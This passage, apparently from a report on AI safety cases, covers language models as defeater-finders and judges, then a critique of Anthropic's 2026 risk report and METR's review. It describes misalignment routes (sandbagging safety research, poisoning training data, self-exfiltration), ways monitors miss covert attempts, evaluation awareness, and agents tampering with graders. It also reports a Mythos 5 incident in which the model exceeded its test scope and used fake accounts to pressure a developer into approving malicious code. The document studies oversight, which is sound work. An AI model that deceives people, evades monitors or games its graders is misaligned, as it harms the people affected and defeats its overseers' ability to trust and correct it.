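A proposed defeater can be useful even if it is wrong, because people can investigate it before acting on it. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in an engineering project's report. Both listed doubts about the soundness of the tools, the completeness of the requirements and the assumptions about hardware. Gemini also listed doubts about the logic of the assurance case, and ChatGPT listed missing version control. Neither found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they did find its general class.

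Bloomfield then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to two lists of defeaters, the formula is

```
estimated total  =  (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists
```

If each model lists 40 defeaters and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The two models have found 60 between them, so about 20 remain. Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70, but called the exercise speculative in the talk. The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Two models trained on similar text will tend to find and miss the same defeaters, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

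Models can produce far more defeaters than a team can read, so an automatic quality score would help. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 wrote for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had scored, from 0 to 2, how specifically each defeater stated what was wrong, where and why. They often disagreed, with agreement ranging from −0.02, no better than chance, to 0.44.

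Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier mainly on defeaters where the reviewers agreed and tested it on the rest. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, apparently counting a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer. Such a match is easy when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, because either mark counts. For the collider, one reviewer gave the top mark for "what" to 42 of the 50 test defeaters, so a program that always gave the top mark would have matched that reviewer alone 84% of the time. The classifier gave the top mark to 47 of the 50. Compared with one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

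Even a perfect version would measure how well a defeater is written, not whether it is true or important, so it would rank a precise but unimportant defeater above a vague one that pointed to a fatal flaw.

### Judging the whole case

*LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published GSN cases. The researchers wrote step-by-step instructions for checking four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, its form is correct, it is expressed completely and clearly, and it withstands criticism. The instructions included a fixed notation for each issue and suggested fix. With three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, the models produced 960 reviews.

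The models gave the cases middling marks on average, but their agreement on individual marks was close to chance, between −0.16 and 0.15. This measure overstates how far apart the models were, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. Even so, a single model's mark is clearly weak evidence of a case's quality.

There was no answer key, so one author rated all the reviews. The step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but even with detailed instructions and an example, its reviews averaged about 2.7 for usefulness on a scale from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful).

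One assurance case, for a pain-relief pump, labels two different goals "G3". The goal stating that the designers have dealt with overinfusion has no support, but the one covering underinfusion does. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported goal, while Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels and unsupported goals. A short structural checker would find all of these, so a developer should run one first and use the model to look for problems of meaning.

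Language models are also hard to trust as reviewers. Ikhwantri and colleagues built two small classifiers that decide whether one node of an assurance case supports another, then had the product's owner and the model Qwen2.5 judge whether the decisions were right. In one comparison, the owner accepted 50% of the first classifier's decisions and 17% of the second's. Qwen2.5 accepted 11% and 39%, reversing the owner's ranking. The samples were small, and the owner co-wrote the study.

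### The struggle and the report

A better model would probably overlook fewer duplicate labels, but Bloomfield's main worry would grow as models write better. Producing a safety case takes effort, and although some of it is wasted on long documents and clumsy tools, some of it is how engineers come to understand the system. British nuclear regulation treats the safety case as a way to show this understanding. Bloomfield describes AI's output as "articulate and persuasive, beguiling", and a machine-written case could look just as good without anyone having gained that understanding.

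Suppose an engineer works through the file-editing agent's tools one by one to justify C1. The engineer may ask what else reads the project folder and discover that a build server runs scripts from it, which disproves the assumption that the agent reaches the disk only through its tools. A colleague who receives the same tree from a model finds that assumption reasonable and approves it, without learning about the build server.

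This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured understanding. Chen and colleagues recorded time and similarity. A better trial would have one team write a case by hand and another edit a model's draft, then ask both teams about hazards that the documents do not mention.

The argument for machine review is that human experts are scarce, disagree about defeaters, and can't reread several hundred pages after every update. A model can reread them at little cost, and the team still has to think in order to answer its objections. Bloomfield accepts this and suggests that searching for defeaters with a model can build understanding. The concern that models replace the team's own thinking is therefore much stronger for machine-written drafts than for machine-written criticism.

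Criticism can still become a distraction. If a model raises 200 doubts and only five matter, a tired team may dismiss all 200. Bloomfield found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace real thought. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For instance, a developer could answer dozens of easy objections to make a case look well tested. The paper proposes recording why each defeater was included or dismissed, so other reviewers can check the reasoning.

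### Reviewers with the same blind spot

Repeated review helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each model finds a given flaw with probability 0.3. Ten independent reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. Suppose instead that no model can find 40% of flaws, and each model independently finds any other flaw half the time. Each still finds 30% of flaws overall, but ten of them together miss slightly more than 40%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring that below 40%.

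Earlier studies of model judges suggest that real panels are closer to the second case. The problem is worse if the same model writes, translates and reviews the case. A model that missed symbolic links when writing the test for C2 may miss them again when looking for defeaters. If the deployed agent also runs on that model, one misunderstanding could affect the system and every check on it. A related reviewer might also be lenient on purpose, and Bloomfield lists scheming among the new complications of using AI for this work.

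Different models, human experts and fixed programs all reduce the overlap, but a developer has to measure by how much. None of the experiments on whole cases counted how many known flaws a reviewer found. Planting flaws would make that count possible, as it did for release gates and for the translators in *FaithformBench*. A developer could give reviewers four copies of a case: one with a circular argument, one with the reworded C3, one with a test that omits symbolic links and one left unchanged. The flaws should come from past incidents or from people outside the project, because a model asked to invent them would probably choose flaws it can already find.

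## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: what human reviewers found

Planted flaws test whether a reviewer can find known errors, but a safety argument for a real frontier model has no list of errors to check the reviewer's findings against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the argument in October.

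The report is 186 pages long and also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. It assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly stronger overall.

### Eight claims behind a rating of "low"

The misalignment section is about a model with powerful access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government. The model could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. For instance, a model could hold back effort on safety research, poison its successors' training data or copy itself to outside computers.

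The top claim is that this risk is low. Anthropic rated it "very low" in February and thinks the evidence could still support that rating.

The argument divides misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it and by how much of a model's behaviour it affects. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across many situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only on particular inputs. For each type, the risk is roughly a product:

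```
risk  =  how likely the misalignment is
         × the harm it would do if nothing stopped it
         × the chance that safeguards fail to stop it
```

Six of the eight claims concern these factors or the evidence for them:

| Misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
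| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on, for example by planning harm without leaving signs a monitor would notice. This claim supports most of the other claims in the table. If it is false, an absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that the models are safe.

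Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so it serves the same purpose as the side-claim about risk models in the cyber inability argument. It rests largely on Anthropic having thought hard about other routes to catastrophe. Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone deliberately introduces.

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the models misbehaved in obvious ways. Misalignment is unlikely to appear in use without first appearing in training. And the alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests and audits, found none in the new models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic became less confident in the reason based on deliberately misaligned models.

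The main argument for Claim 5 is that a model with harmful goals would probably make many attempts, some would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then respond. Repeated attempts make detection more likely only if each one has its own chance of being caught. If the monitor cannot recognise the method at all, it will not catch the model however many times it tries.

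The chain is also weak where it requires monitors to see the attempts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that a later part of the document deals with an instance in which agents ran unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Some harms also need only one successful attempt. A monitor that reads logs afterwards cannot recall a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, so Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats.

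Multiplying the factors is correct only if each is estimated given the ones before it. A misaligned model that is good at concealment could get past both the alignment assessment and the monitors, so their failures may be correlated. Anthropic's wording reflects part of this problem, since the company calls safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to work.

### Why METR agreed and was still not reassured

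In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. To cause a catastrophe by one of the eight routes, a model would have to do many difficult things in a row without anyone noticing, and the reviewers doubted that these models could. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

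Anthropic makes the same point about capability in support of Claim 4, but as one reason among many. The difference matters because a conclusion that rests on good training and monitoring may still hold for a more capable model, while one that rests on limited capability weakens with each improvement, as the cyber inability argument did. A program that recorded only the verdict on the top claim would miss this difference and show Anthropic and METR in agreement.

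There are already signs that the argument from limited capability will not hold for long. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. In simulations where testers told models to escape a weak sandbox, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. These abilities are close to the covert capabilities that Claim 1 rules out. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the team had expected.

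Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The risk could still be low, but the report's evidence would not be a good reason to think so. Under the confirmation measure from Assurance 2.0, evidence scores near zero if it would look much the same whether the risk was high or low.

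The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples acted as defeaters and led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who checked every sentence of the public version, by hand or by program, would therefore have judged Claim 5 too favourably.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They based it on the internal report alone, so they did not run the models or inspect the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A veto still matters because outsiders cannot know how many reviews a company has blocked. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is even less independent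 because Claude belongs to the model family under assessment.

### What a program could have raised

Three problems with the report are the kind a program can find. METR raised only the one about the threshold, in a separate review of the report's section on automated research.

| Problem | Who pointed it out | What a program could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at Anthropic had analysed the transcripts of a serious incident | Anthropic | Refuse to mark Claim 2 as supported until every logged incident has an analysis |
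| The assessment covers models up to 15 July | Anthropic | Compare the models in use with the models covered |
| A measured speed-up of 1.97 is very close to a threshold of 2 | METR | Compare the whole range of estimates with the threshold |
| The methods might not notice a higher risk | METR | Run the methods on planted examples, if people supply good ones |
| Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | METR | Very little, without a person to interpret the withheld examples |
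| Limited capability carries the conclusion | METR | Recalculate the verdict without one support, once people have assigned weights |

The missing result came from a capture-the-flag challenge that AISI gave Mythos 5 in July 2026, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI disclosed the behaviour on 4 August, but Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report. Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, three days after METR's review.

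A program could have kept Claim 2 open until then, but a person would still have had to judge what the analysis meant for the claim. Claim 2 rests on a view that the misalignment seen so far comes from trying too hard to complete a task. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and deceiving a stranger to finish a task could either fit that view or undermine it.

A check on model versions would be simpler, but it would have failed soon after publication because, by November, Anthropic had also assessed Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The program would correctly flag the gap, but only people could judge which of the eight claims carry over to these models.

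A simple comparison with a threshold can mislead. Anthropic had set a warning threshold at twice its rate of progress before AI assistance, and its public report described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The line `speedup < 2` returns true for 1.97, so a developer who relied on it would report that the threshold had not been crossed. A check that compared the upper end of the estimate with 2 would have flagged the case for a human decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

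The reviewers' doubt about Anthropic's methods took more judgement. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned models serve as planted faults, and a program could rerun the assessment to confirm that it still rejects them. But Anthropic describes their behaviour as unsubtle, so catching them shows only that the assessment can detect obvious cases. The reviewers had to consider how it would do against a model that hid its aims. Nobody can confidently build such a model as a test, because nobody has a verified example of a capable model that hides its aims well.

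### Models that suspect a test

A test of the file-editing agent's delete tool works because the tool cannot detect that it is being tested, whereas a capable language model often can. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does, and Anthropic asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspicion affects the model's choices. For each transcript in its automated audit, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts,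 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% doesn't contradict the 96%, because the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the 43% figure doesn't show how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that expects a test might behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

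Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) observed the second possibility when they recreated the July incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is not comparable evidence of alignment, since an aligned model and a misaligned one that wants to pass would both behave well.

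Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a violation, which would normally put its violation rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of those runs, and the developer decides that they can't be trusted, only 40 remain and the upper bound rises to about 7%. Even that bound holds only if the 40 runs resemble real use, and they may just be the ones with the least interesting tasks.

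Automatic reruns can make things worse. When a developer runs the same suite on every new version, results may improve steadily because the models behave better or because they recognise the suite more easily, and a release gate would record a pass either way. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

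A gate could at least record how often the model suspects it is being tested, alongside the pass rate, and withdraw the result from the safety case if suspicion rises above a set limit. The measure of suspicion must not depend on what the model writes, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Developers can also run pairs of tests that differ only in how artificial they look, and compare the model's behaviour. METR (2026) had already raised the problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that awareness of tests might weaken the alignment assessment.

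Monitoring models in real use avoids part of the difficulty, because a model has less reason to suspect that real work is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. However, a model may still mistake real work for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, Claude had been told during the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

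Some AI agents have also interfered with the systems that grade them. When this happens, a recorded pass doesn't show that the agent passed the test, and rerunning the test can reproduce a false result as reliably as a true one. The grader and its records therefore need to be out of the agent's reach, and a person should compare a sample of grades with what happened. If the sample contains even one violation, the developer has to set aside every result from that grader until someone has explained the violation.

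### What an outsider would need to rerun the evidence

METR's October reviewers could read the argument but not repeat the work behind it. To rerun the evidence for a rating of "low", an outside party would need:

- the exact models, including internal ones such as Model 2, with the settings and tools that staff use;
- the test scenarios, the software that runs them and the grading code;
- the monitors, with their instructions and alarm levels, and logs of real internal use to try them on;
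- permission to change the tests, because repeating the same ones would repeat their blind spots;
- the right to publish a result that the company dislikes.

Secure enclaves, which let AVERI test a Google model without seeing it, could help with the models and test questions. They help less with the monitors, because a person has to read the agents' logs to decide whether a monitor missed something, and those logs contain the company's research.

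A reviewer's request for evidence can lead a developer to find gaps in it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for break-ins and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other case as severe. A program could have caught the gap by comparing the transcripts searched with a complete list of runs that had internet access, but Anthropic wrongly believed that the missing runs had none.

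METR's access has since improved. Anthropic shared the private risk report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether any redaction affected them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same files might have reached a different verdict.

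This much secrecy is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is more sensitive, though, because rivals could copy whatever explains it.

A public safety case could still include a confidential node. The developer would publish a hash of the hidden evidence and a reviewer's signed statement about it, much like the expert attestations in Zhao's framework. The public would have to trust the reviewer's account of what the evidence showed.
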